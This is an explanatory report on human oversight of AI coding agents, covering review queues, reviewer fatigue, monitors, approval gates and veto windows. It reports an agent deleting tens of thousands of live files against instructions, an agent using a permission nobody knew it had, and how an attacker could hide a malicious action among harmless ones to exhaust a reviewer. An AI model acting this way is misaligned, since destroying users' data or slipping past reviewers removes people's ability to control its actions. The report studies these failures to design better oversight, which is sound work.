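A developer's own computer often has no such delay. In September 2026 a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The user's post, since deleted, is the only source for the story, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the claim as an allegation.

The user had told the agent to repair copies of some software and leave the originals alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last involved clearing out an old test folder that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the user's live files. The cleanup followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted.

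At a steady rate, that is about 540 files a second. A user who stopped the agent after 10 seconds would have lost roughly 5,400 files. The instruction to leave the originals alone did not help, apparently because the agent did not recognize that it was deleting them. It reported the damage afterward, too late to save any files.

The user's version history could not restore the files either. Git still had their names, but the cleanup had deleted the stored contents, which were on the same computer, and there was no copy elsewhere. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* points out that, according to Claude Code's documentation, its undo feature covers only changes made with the agent's own editing tools, not deletions by shell commands. A sandbox that let the agent write only to the test folder would have blocked the deletions if it checked where each junction led. Even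 without a sandbox, the user could have recovered the files from a recent copy on another machine that the agent couldn't reach.

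## Finished agent work: reviewers who check after the fact

The agents in section 7 caused damage while they were still working. Most code is less urgent to review, because it has no effect until somebody merges it into the version of the program that a company runs. Many developers therefore let an agent work unattended and check the result at the end. The agent often submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can read, comment on and approve.

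A pull request that needs a person's approval is an approval gate with a safe default. The pressure on the reviewer comes from the length of her queue and from deadlines. If she has an hour a day for reviews and 5 requests arrive, she can spend 12 minutes on each, or 6 minutes if agents double the number of requests.

### An experiment with defects that passed the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python checked a coding agent's work. Each participant did six short tasks, such as adding up members' bills. The agent wrote the code, and the participant could then read it, edit it, run it on made-up inputs or question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic tests before the participant could submit it. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions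 and did not guarantee correct code.

In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, an error that the tests did not catch. In the billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the total was not zero.

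Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. This rate can't be compared with the 13.6 percent of dangerous commands that testers stopped at permission prompts, because the two tasks are too different. The result depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants resolved 9 of 12 in the billing task but only 1 of 12 in a scheduling task, where the code wrongly joined classes that ran back to back.

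Participants who missed a defect were usually confident in the solution, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79 percent). Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, so a manager could learn little by asking reviewers how sure they were. Skill made more difference. The six beginners resolved 17 percent of silent defects and the seven advanced programmers 57 percent, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect.

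The researchers also traced how far each participant got.

| Outcome | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Checked a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
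| Fixed it without a targeted check | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the required tests, so a reminder to check the code would mostly have reached people who were already checking it. Many of them ran checks that could not have exposed the defect, or asked the agent to review its own work. They needed guidance on what to test, which a general alert doesn't include.

### Whether more time catches more defects

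Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes came after detection, because the clock ran until participants submitted their work, and anyone who found a defect then had to repair it and test the repair. This makes the difference a weaker argument for giving reviewers more time.

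Comparing the tasks also weakens the case that reviewers only need more time. The billing task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time, 6.1 minutes. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on the scheduling task and almost always missed its defect. A few more minutes would hardly have helped someone who kept rerunning an example that could not reveal the error.

Other results suggest that careful reading did help. Participants who resolved a defect spent 62 percent of the task not typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. They may have been reading and thinking, or waiting while the agent made a repair. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other felt, on average, that they had been more thorough on the one they resolved. Longer checks probably found more defects, and each defect found probably made the task longer.

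An experimenter could separate the two by assigning review times at random. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) is a model for this. Its participants made decisions with advice from an AI system. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each decision and could not move on early. Some of the advice was wrong in cases where participants knew enough to correct it. A similar trial with code could give some reviewers five minutes and others ten.

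Experiments that put people under time pressure have had mixed results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants made an estimate, saw an AI system's figure and could then revise their own. On average they moved about halfway toward the AI's figure, and they appeared to give it more weight when they were short of time. But Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014), in *Time Pressure*, found that people under pressure reviewed software requirements more efficiently, with no statistically significant loss of effectiveness. Those 54 people were not reviewing an AI's work, and the experiment may have missed a small loss. The time test in section 1 could reconcile the two results, because losing spare minutes may do a reviewer little harm until she has less time than the work requires.

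### What one failure does for the next review

A failed test is a warning in the sense of section 1. Participants readily found the fault when the tests failed and a comment described it. The researchers could also check whether a failed test made people more careful on later tasks, where no alert appeared.

When a silent defect came on the task right after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50 percent). When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9.1 percent). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly renews people's attention and that a single success may be enough for them to lose it. If they are right, a company that relies on alerts to keep reviewers careful would get about one careful review per alert.

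The samples are very small, and the 11 tasks came from only six people. Even if one treats every task as independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, at about 29 to 71 percent for the first group and almost 0 to 41 percent for the second. In the second group, the silent defect was always the last task in a round of three, when participants may have been tired. The researchers' test gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold, and they call the result suggestive.

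Overall, participants detected silent defects at about the same rate before and after the visible failure in a round, resolving 39 percent of the earlier ones and 40 percent of the later ones. (The two groups above add up to 13 of 35, or 37 percent rather than 40, so the published figures disagree by one task.) The comparison is imperfect because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

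The fading effect of a failure doesn't fully explain the 9.1 percent, because participants should then have returned to the overall rate of about 39 percent, or 4 of the 11 defects. Either the correct task made them less careful than they had been at the start, or chance accounts for part of the drop. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a warning helps with the next item, and it gives no sign of a lasting benefit.

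Participants caught 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done, and some learned that code they had trusted was wrong. In the second round they made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks addressed the requirements of the task. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. They also had good reason to expect another trap, which a developer at work may not have. Still, the result somewhat supports the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues, described in section 6, that companies plant known errors, especially if reviewers then find out which ones they missed.

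### The shortcuts developers take

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Most used agents daily, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers set limits in advance, agreed on a plan with the agent and reviewed what it produced, but they rarely watched it work.

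They found this review difficult because there was so much code and they had not written it themselves. When they asked the agent to fix something, they felt they had to read everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts as well. If a change takes 12 minutes to read and needs two rounds of fixes, the reviewer can spend 36 minutes reading. The developers had adopted four shortcuts:

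- They review the agent's plan and assume that the agent followed it.
- They accept code that passes its tests.
- They skim the code, the agent's explanations or its summary for anything odd.
- They trust the agent when they know too little to judge its work, for example in an unfamiliar programming language.

The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* show how the second shortcut can fail. One participant in that experiment said he had assumed his solution was correct because it passed the tests. The fourth shortcut leads developers to rely on the agent most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. One of the developers interviewed gives the same prompt to two agents and feels safer when they agree, but this comparison helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

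Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can read everything that agents produce. A developer in their study said that watching every step is "not scalable if I have to move fast". Some participants also review more carefully when the stakes are higher. One lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes, while another reads and approves every line of code that will join a larger system.

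Another developer argued that people could skip reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. Reviewing tests may be quicker than reviewing code, but somebody still has to think of testing a refund. The interviews can't show how often any of these shortcuts lets a defect through. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and the shortcuts may be riskier with larger ones.

### A company that doubled its output

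*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures how review changes when agents produce much more code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In early 2025, an active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, and the company labeled about 90 percent of all requests as AI-authored.

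Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company relied increasingly on automated review (see table).

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
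| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The falling percentages apply to a growing total. For every 1,000 pull requests the company used to have, it now had about 3,100, so the number that no person reviewed rose from roughly 110 to 990. The number with a written comment also rose, from about 390 to 650, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per reviewer rose by only about a tenth. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed careful reading, but the pattern suggests that reviewers had little more attention to give.

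AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show that reviewers spent longer reading. Reviewers wrote about 9 percent more comments on the AI-authored requests, but the number of review rounds did not change.

Across the company, delays grew during 2025 and then shrank. At the peak, nine in ten merged requests were finished within about 66 hours of the first work on them. Among requests that received written comments, the figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase in volume. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting more code bypass careful human review, which had not become faster.

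*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merged slightly faster on average than people's, the opposite of what He and colleagues found. It suggests that agents may get narrower tasks. Both findings can be true, because He and colleagues compared requests of similar size by the same author.

Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that people review less as agents write more. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on developers' posts, including one titled "AI Hasn't Made Developers Faster, It's Made Their Review Queues Longer!" *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, where people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no detected use of AI and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with detected use. That gap disappears when the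 results are weighted by contributor, so a minority of prolific contributors may account for it. The review rate fell below 30 percent for a group the paper calls "fleet operators", but it had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents. About 61 percent had no recorded review, 23 percent had reviews only from other agents, and 16 percent showed some human participation. A missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a developer can read her agent's work and merge it without leaving a comment.

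### What merge and revert rates can show

The company's usual measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the week after an AI-authored change merged, the developer responsible for it was more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base, but was also more likely, by about the same margin, to open a new feature. These developers seem to have been busier in general, with no special increase in repairs.

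These results are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If AI-authored changes had often broken the product immediately, developers would probably have undone many more of them. He et al. claim no more than that, and they say they cannot rule out some loss of quality.

The merge rate is the weakest of these measures because it records the reviewers' own decisions, and it would rise if they approved every request without reading it. A revert happens only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of patching it. The billing defect from *Looks Fine to Me* would have passed its tests and merged, and might have stayed in the program until a customer asked about a missing refund.

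The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts grows. According to estimates by He and colleagues, AI use multiplied each developer's pull requests by 1.8 and reverts by 1.4, so the share reverted fell by about 22 percent.

The company may also have applied its AI label more often to safer changes, which would make AI-labeled changes look better in the comparison. Neither merges nor reverts show whether the code has an undiscovered security hole or will be hard to maintain. To learn what reviewers miss, the company could ask experts to examine a random sample of merged changes.

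### An alert within half an hour

OpenAI uses an AI system to select which finished sessions people should look at. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), this monitor covers at least 99.9 percent of the traffic from coding agents OpenAI uses internally. It reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end and alerts human teams to suspicious ones. In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests.

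That is about 7 alerts a day. If each takes 20 minutes to investigate, one person could handle them all in less than two and a half hours, whereas no team could read millions of sessions. The monitor gives people enough time for careful review, provided it selects the right sessions. The coverage figure doesn't show how much trouble the monitor detects, because it measures only how much the monitor reads.

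The 30 minutes start when the session ends. If an agent does something harmful ten minutes into a three-hour session, the alert may come 3 hours and 20 minutes after the action, and somebody still has to read it. A reviewer can still reject a pending pull request or cancel a deletion that the hosting company holds for 48 hours. She can replace a password that the agent exposed, though someone may already have used it. She can't undo a leak of customer data or the loss of a database that has no backup.

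New code can also take effect before the alert arrives. Late in He and colleagues' study, the company began approving some pull requests automatically. If such a change merges and reaches customers ten minutes after the agent finishes, a monitor that takes 30 minutes can only help limit the damage. To prevent the damage, the company would have to hold each merge until the monitor had finished and someone had dealt with any alert.

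## An AI review workflow designed around the reviewer's time

Suppose a travel company lets AI agents maintain its live booking system. On an ordinary eight-hour day, the agents propose 96 changes, or 12 an hour. Each change appears on a single reviewer's screen, and she has ten minutes to veto it before it takes effect. More than half take effect before she has finished reviewing them, even though she needs only 4 minutes for an average change, because the changes wait in line behind one another.

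The company is invented, though its problems are the ones in the earlier cases. It could redesign the work in this order:

1. List what the agents can do, and how long each action can be undone.
2. Remove the actions the agents don't need.
3. Make as many of the others as possible reversible, or delay them.
4. Hold the few that are neither until a person approves them.
5. Decide what happens when nobody answers.
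6. Give the reviewers enough time for the requests that remain.
7. Add warnings.
8. Test the reviewers, and return to step 2 if they fail.

### Listing the actions and their windows

The list should start from what the agents' accounts permit, because the agent at PocketOS used a permission that nobody knew it had. For each action, the team then works out when the effect becomes impractical to undo, which is when the review window ends. This is often sooner than the team would expect from its backups. An agent can correct a wrong room price in a second, but customers may already have booked at that price. A week-old copy of a database still holds the original rows, but other records may now depend on the changed ones.

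| Action | Per day | Treatment | Review window afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a stored password | 8 | Removed: a separate program logs in for the agent | None needed |
| Release new code | 40 | Reversible: 1 customer in 50 gets it first, and the old version stays ready | Days, less for any harm to customers |
| Edit booking records | 16 | Reversible: the system first saves the old records | Up to 7 days |
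| Delete storage | 6 | Delayed | 7 days |
| Email customers | 12 | Held | No limit |
| Refund a payment | 10 | Held | No limit |
| Give an outsider access | 4 | Held | No limit |

Software then has to apply the list to each request. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a hosting company, advises in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that fixed rules should do this. A language model that reads the same material as the agent could be misled by the same hidden instructions and rate a dangerous action as harmless. AWS would use a model's rating only as an extra input that the rules check again. Any action missing from the list should go to a person.

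AWS's guidance is inconsistent about how much to send to reviewers. Its security page suggests that only actions that read data should run without review and that even a low-risk change needs one reviewer. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* instead lets agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions alone, calls for operators to be notified of medium-risk ones, and requires approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. For the travel company, the first rule would leave almost every request in the review queue, while the second would remove most of them, provided the company had made them reversible.

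### Removing, reversing and delaying

Removing the agents' access to passwords takes 8 requests a day out of the queue. The agents still need to log in to other services, so a separate program logs in for them without showing them the password. The team also has to search old files and settings for forgotten passwords, since an agent that finds one can bypass the program.

New code accounts for 40 of the 96 requests. The company keeps the old version running, sends 1 customer in 50 to the new one, and has software switch everyone back if errors increase. If a release breaks the payment page for five minutes, about 2 percent of the bookings made in those minutes fail instead of all of them. This harm is small and no longer depends on how fast the reviewer works. A defect that causes no errors, like the ignored refunds in section 8, would not trigger the switch, so the code still needs a review.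 The reviewer can do it before or after the release, without a deadline.

Before an agent edits booking records, the system saves a copy of the old records where the agent cannot access it. Deletions wait seven days, so the delay lasts longer than a long weekend, unlike the 48 hours in section 7. One person reads the list of pending deletions each morning. The six deletions take her 12 minutes, at 2 minutes each, and she chooses when to review them. The company pays for the extra storage and keeps some personal data a week longer.

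These changes leave 26 requests a day for approval, or a little over 3 an hour.

### Holding what is left

Sending emails, issuing refunds and giving outsiders access are hard or impossible to undo, so the workflow holds these actions until a reviewer approves them. AWS recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences in the same place where she approves or refuses. She should first see facts from the company's own records, such as "4,200 customers will get this message" or "this account can read passport numbers", and then the agent's reasons, because those may be persuasive but wrong.

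Some of the 26 are routine enough for a standing approval, which AWS allows if it covers only one command, pattern or resource and someone can revoke it. The company might let agents refund up to $50 to the card that paid, at most 20 times a day, with the approval expiring after a month. An agent that misused the approval could cost the company up to $1,000 a day, and the manager who signs it knows that limit in advance. The allow-rules for "python" in section 6 had no such limit.

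### What silence should mean

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published a scale of automation with ten levels. At level 1 a person does the whole job, and at level 10 the computer decides everything, including whether to tell anyone. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if a person approves. At level 6, it tells the person what it has chosen and goes ahead unless she stops it. In the original scale, the computer tells her in plenty of time to stop it, but in a widely used later version, which Sheridan helped to write in 2000, she has only a restricted time to veto.

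Level 5 is the approval gate of section 1, and level 6 is the veto window. A team can choose between them by comparing costs. If a proportion *p* of requests are harmful, *H* is the cost of letting a harmful one through and *D* the cost of blocking a good one until somebody answers, silence should mean "no" whenever

*p × H > (1 − p) × D.*

Suppose 1 request in 100 is harmful. A bad email to all customers would cost $20,000, and delaying a good one costs $20. Letting unanswered emails go out then costs an average of $200 per request, while blocking them costs about $20. For a code release that software can reverse within minutes, the harm might be only $500, so going ahead costs $5 on average and is cheaper than waiting. The team will have to guess *p*, the share of requests that are harmful, but a rough guess is enough when the costs differ this much. Emails should wait unless fewer than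 about 1 in 1,000 are harmful.

Waiting for a reviewer can sometimes do harm. If an agent detects a break-in at 3 a.m. and wants to lock the account responsible, holding the request until morning helps the intruder. The company can let the agent act first, as long as the lock is temporary and a person can lift it. A safe default may be to act, as when a car stops itself because its driver hasn't responded.

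Requests for approval can also stall the agents indefinitely. AWS therefore recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer and finally defaults to a safe outcome, usually blocking the action.

Experiments give some support to asking for consent. In 2002 Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper had 12 people supervise one, two or four simulated drones. The participants controlled the drones by hand, approved each of the computer's proposals, or vetoed those they disliked. For some of them, the computer's advice was wrong 5 percent of the time. Approving each proposal had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives, although the effects on workload and trust depended on the other conditions.

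People can approve an action without understanding it. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter (2001) gave 30 airline pilots eight simulated descents in which an instruction from air traffic control, or the way the aircraft's computer would carry it out, conflicted with something else. The pilots had to approve the computer's actions, but they often missed the conflict, particularly when they were short of time. They were most likely to miss it when the computer was going to do more than they expected. A reviewer faces the same difficulty when an AI agent asked to tidy up test data would also delete live data.

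### The Patriot errors of 2003

Patriot, an American air defense system, offers both kinds of control. In semi-automatic mode the crew must authorize each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. In a third case, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar.

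The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18 percent of engagements hit friendly aircraft and called that rate unacceptable. The figure matches two friendly aircraft among eleven targets, if the other nine were the Iraqi missiles that Patriots appear to have shot down.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" in a published summary of its investigation, according to MIT Technology Review. The magazine also reports that all 40 American batteries were set to a high degree of automation. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its crews should have had a larger role in choosing targets. Even with more time, a crew would still have seen misleading information, since the board also found that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and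 that Patriot could not combine its own radar data with data from other sensors.

John Hawley, a psychologist who had first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, examined the errors in a 2017 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, *Patriot Wars*. He was more concerned with how automation had changed the crews' work. It had left them supervising a machine, which people do badly for long periods, and the Army had not prepared them for it. The Army had partly acknowledged this in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), saying that twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills crews needed to keep track of aircraft.

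*Automation*, a chapter of the FAA's design standard, also warns that people cannot stay aware of a system's condition by watching passively, and that less active involvement may slow their response in an emergency. A veto window encourages this passivity because on most days a reviewer can do nothing without consequence.

Patriot crews had good reason to use automatic mode. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a flight time of 6 to 7 minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and 3 to 4 for another, and crews had less time than that because they first had to detect the missile. The slides include estimates that failing to fire could kill thousands of people, and firing on a friendly aircraft fewer than ten. If an operator didn't respond in time, neither firing nor holding fire was a safe default. A travel company has a much safer default, because holding an email harms almost nobody.

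### Working the queue

The company's original arrangement can be worked out with the simplest standard model of a queue. It assumes one line and one reviewer, who takes requests in order. Requests arrive at random, and review times also vary randomly around their average. Let *λ* be the number of requests that arrive per hour and *μ* the number she can review per hour. The share of her time that she is busy is *ρ = λ/μ*, and then

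*average wait = ρ / (μ − λ)*

*chance of waiting longer than t = ρ·e^(−(μ − λ)t).*

At 4 minutes each, she can review 15 requests an hour. She gets 12, so she is busy 80 percent of the time. The average wait is 0.8/(15 − 12) of an hour, or 16 minutes. After 10 minutes, a sixth of an hour, the share still waiting is 0.8 × e^(−(15 − 12)/6), or about 49 percent. These changes go live before she has opened them. When the time for the review itself is included, the share unfinished after 10 minutes is e^(−(15 − 12)/6), or about 61 percent. On average, about 58 of the day's 96 changes take effect before she decides.

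If the number of requests halves, she is busy 40 percent of the time, and the share still waiting after 10 minutes is 0.4 × e^(−1.5), or about 9 percent. The company can halve the requests without hiring anyone by taking code releases and password requests, which make up 48 of the 96, out of the queue.

| Arrangement | Average wait | Not started when the window closes | Not finished when the window closes |
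|---|---|---|---|
| 12 requests an hour, 10-minute window | 16 min | 49% | 61% |
| The same, with a louder alert | 16 min | 49% | 61% |
| Reviews take 3 minutes instead of 4 | 4.5 min | 16% | 26% |
| 6 requests an hour | 2.7 min | 9% | 22% |
| 12 requests an hour, two reviewers sharing one line | 0.8 min | 1% | 12% |
| 12 requests an hour, 60-minute window | 16 min | 4% | 5% |

A louder alert does not change the result, because the formula contains only the arrival rate, the review rate and the length of the window. In the model, the reviewer already notices every request instantly and starts on it as soon as she is free, so requests are late because she is working on others. In practice, an alert could save some time when she is idle and looking away from the screen, but that would only bring her closer to the first row. A clearer display is more useful if it cuts the review from 4 minutes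 to 3 and she still understands what she reads.

When a reviewer is already busy, a small increase in load can make waits much longer. If requests rise from 12 an hour to 14, the average wait rises from 16 minutes to 56. At 15, the queue grows without limit. A company that has measured its delays in a quiet week may therefore underestimate how much one more agent will add to them. AWS advises monitoring the length of the queue for this reason. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes human oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

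The model is only approximate. If every review took exactly 4 minutes, the average wait would be 8 minutes instead of 16. But agents tend to send requests in bursts, which makes waits longer. The model also leaves out the reviewer's lunch breaks and time off. And it keeps requests in the queue after their windows have closed, while a real team might drop them, which would shorten the queue but leave those requests unreviewed.

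Changing the veto window to an approval gate would stop unreviewed changes from going live, but the queue would remain. Each request would take an average of 20 minutes, 16 in line and 4 in review. At 12 requests an hour, an average of four would be in line or under review at any moment, leaving four agents stalled. These delays would give users a strong reason to turn the gate off. If only the 26 held requests a day went to the reviewer, the average time in line would fall to about 1 minute, and the reviewer would be busy with requests only about a fifth of the time.

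### When more review lets more danger through

In the queue model, the reviewer's hundredth decision is as good as her first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires. A language model, helped by fixed rules, assigned a risk score to each of 125 actions by coding agents. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the reviewer. She made no mistakes until she reached her capacity. After that, her chance of catching a dangerous action fell by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 reviews, that chance would be 90 percent at the thirtieth review, 50 percent at the fiftieth and 20 percent from the sixty-fifth on.

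| Reviews before she tires | Best share to send her | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if she gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending her every action let more danger through than sending her about two thirds of them. Turan assumed the fatigue curve without any measurements and writes that the result follows directly from it. If the reviewer's accuracy were low but constant, sending her everything would let the least danger through, because she would catch some of the actions that would otherwise run without review. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas the testers in section 6 stopped only about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session.

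The two-thirds figure shouldn't guide a real team either. Turan labeled the actions himself and chose hard ones, so 83 of the 125, or 66 percent, needed approval or should never have run. Where 1 request in 100 is dangerous, the best share is probably much lower, because nearly every request would tire the reviewer without giving her anything to catch. Even so, the travel company's original 96 requests a day would exceed all three capacities Turan tried, and 26 a day would exceed the lower two, one of them barely.

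An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. Security teams already know this method from floods of false alarms. In the simulation, with a capacity of 25, a guard that sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious action through 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that sent 26 percent never let it through until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. These results also depend on the assumed curve.

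### Adding warnings last

With these changes in place, the workflow relies little on warnings. The reviewer gets a quiet notice when a request arrives at the gate, and if she misses it, the action waits. Another notice lists the pending deletions each morning. A third goes to the team's manager when the queue passes, say, five requests, because the manager can add a reviewer or slow the agents down.

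The company can reserve one loud alarm for cases such as an agent that repeatedly tries to get around a refusal. The software pauses the agent before sounding the alarm, so whoever responds has time to investigate.

### Testing the reviewers

Airports test their baggage screeners while they work. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener flags it, she sees a message that it was a test, and if she lets it through, she sees what she missed. The airport learns how often each screener catches a threat, which it couldn't learn from real bombs because there are almost none.

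The fake images may also keep screeners alert. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. People seem to give up sooner when they rarely find anything. If 1 in 100 of the travel company's held requests is dangerous, its reviewer will rarely find one, and one planted request a day would raise the share to about 1 in 20.

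The *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding document from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, recommends something similar. A "forced error" mode would make a system produce deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong dose of insulin, to see whether the doctor notices. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted mistake in live use could cause harm. But reviewers in a test environment know that they are being tested. The airport method avoids both problems, since the fake gun isn't in the bag. Approving a planted request at the travel company should likewise have no effect, and the reviewer should learn the result immediately.

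If the company planted one request each working day, it would have planted 50 after ten weeks. If the reviewer stopped 40 of them, her catch rate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 67 to 89 percent. The company handles about 6,500 held requests a year. If 65 of these are dangerous, a reviewer who stops 80 percent lets 13 through. A reviewer with the 13.6 percent catch rate of the testers in section 6 would let 56 through. The company can then decide whether 13 is acceptable. If it isn't, the company should look for another action to remove or limit before it sends the reviewer on a course.

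The planted requests have to resemble the real danger. If they are all obvious commands to delete everything, a high catch rate doesn't show that the reviewer would notice a refund to the wrong account. She may also learn to recognize the fakes by their style.

Checking approval times takes less work, since the software already records them. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed off on them in batches. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the software doesn't use AI and simply matches billing codes to speed up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the software doesn't lead to denials of care,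 because the patients have already been treated. This response addresses the purpose of the reviews but doesn't explain how a doctor could assess a claim in 1.2 seconds.

A team can set the shortest plausible review time for each kind of request. At about 240 words a minute, a common speed for silent reading, 60 words take 15 seconds. A reviewer who approves an unfamiliar request of that length in 3 seconds hasn't read it. A long review time doesn't show that she did read it, because a request left open for ten minutes may have been behind another window for nine of them. Forcing her to wait 15 seconds before clicking would lengthen the recorded times without making her read.

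### What the EU AI Act requires

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act ranks risk measures in roughly the same order as the hierarchy of controls. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. They must then add controls, where appropriate, for risks they cannot eliminate. Last, they must provide information and, where appropriate, training. They must also test the systems against metrics and thresholds they have set beforehand.

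Oversight by people has its own rules, in the European Commission's *Article 14*. It is meant to deal in particular with risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it misbehaves
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done
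- stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

A stop button is of little use against a deletion that takes nine seconds, but the power to reverse an output would include restoring the deleted volume. For some systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, the act requires two competent people to confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. The act's introduction, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that the systems themselves cannot override.

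Neither article sets a minimum time for a person to react, a maximum number of requests per reviewer or a maximum shift length. A regulator could still argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system, as Article 14 requires, if its actions take effect before the reviewer has finished reading. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) mentions a maximum duration for oversight tasks as one of countless requirements that a checklist might contain, but expresses doubt that a checklist would be enough to reduce the risks.

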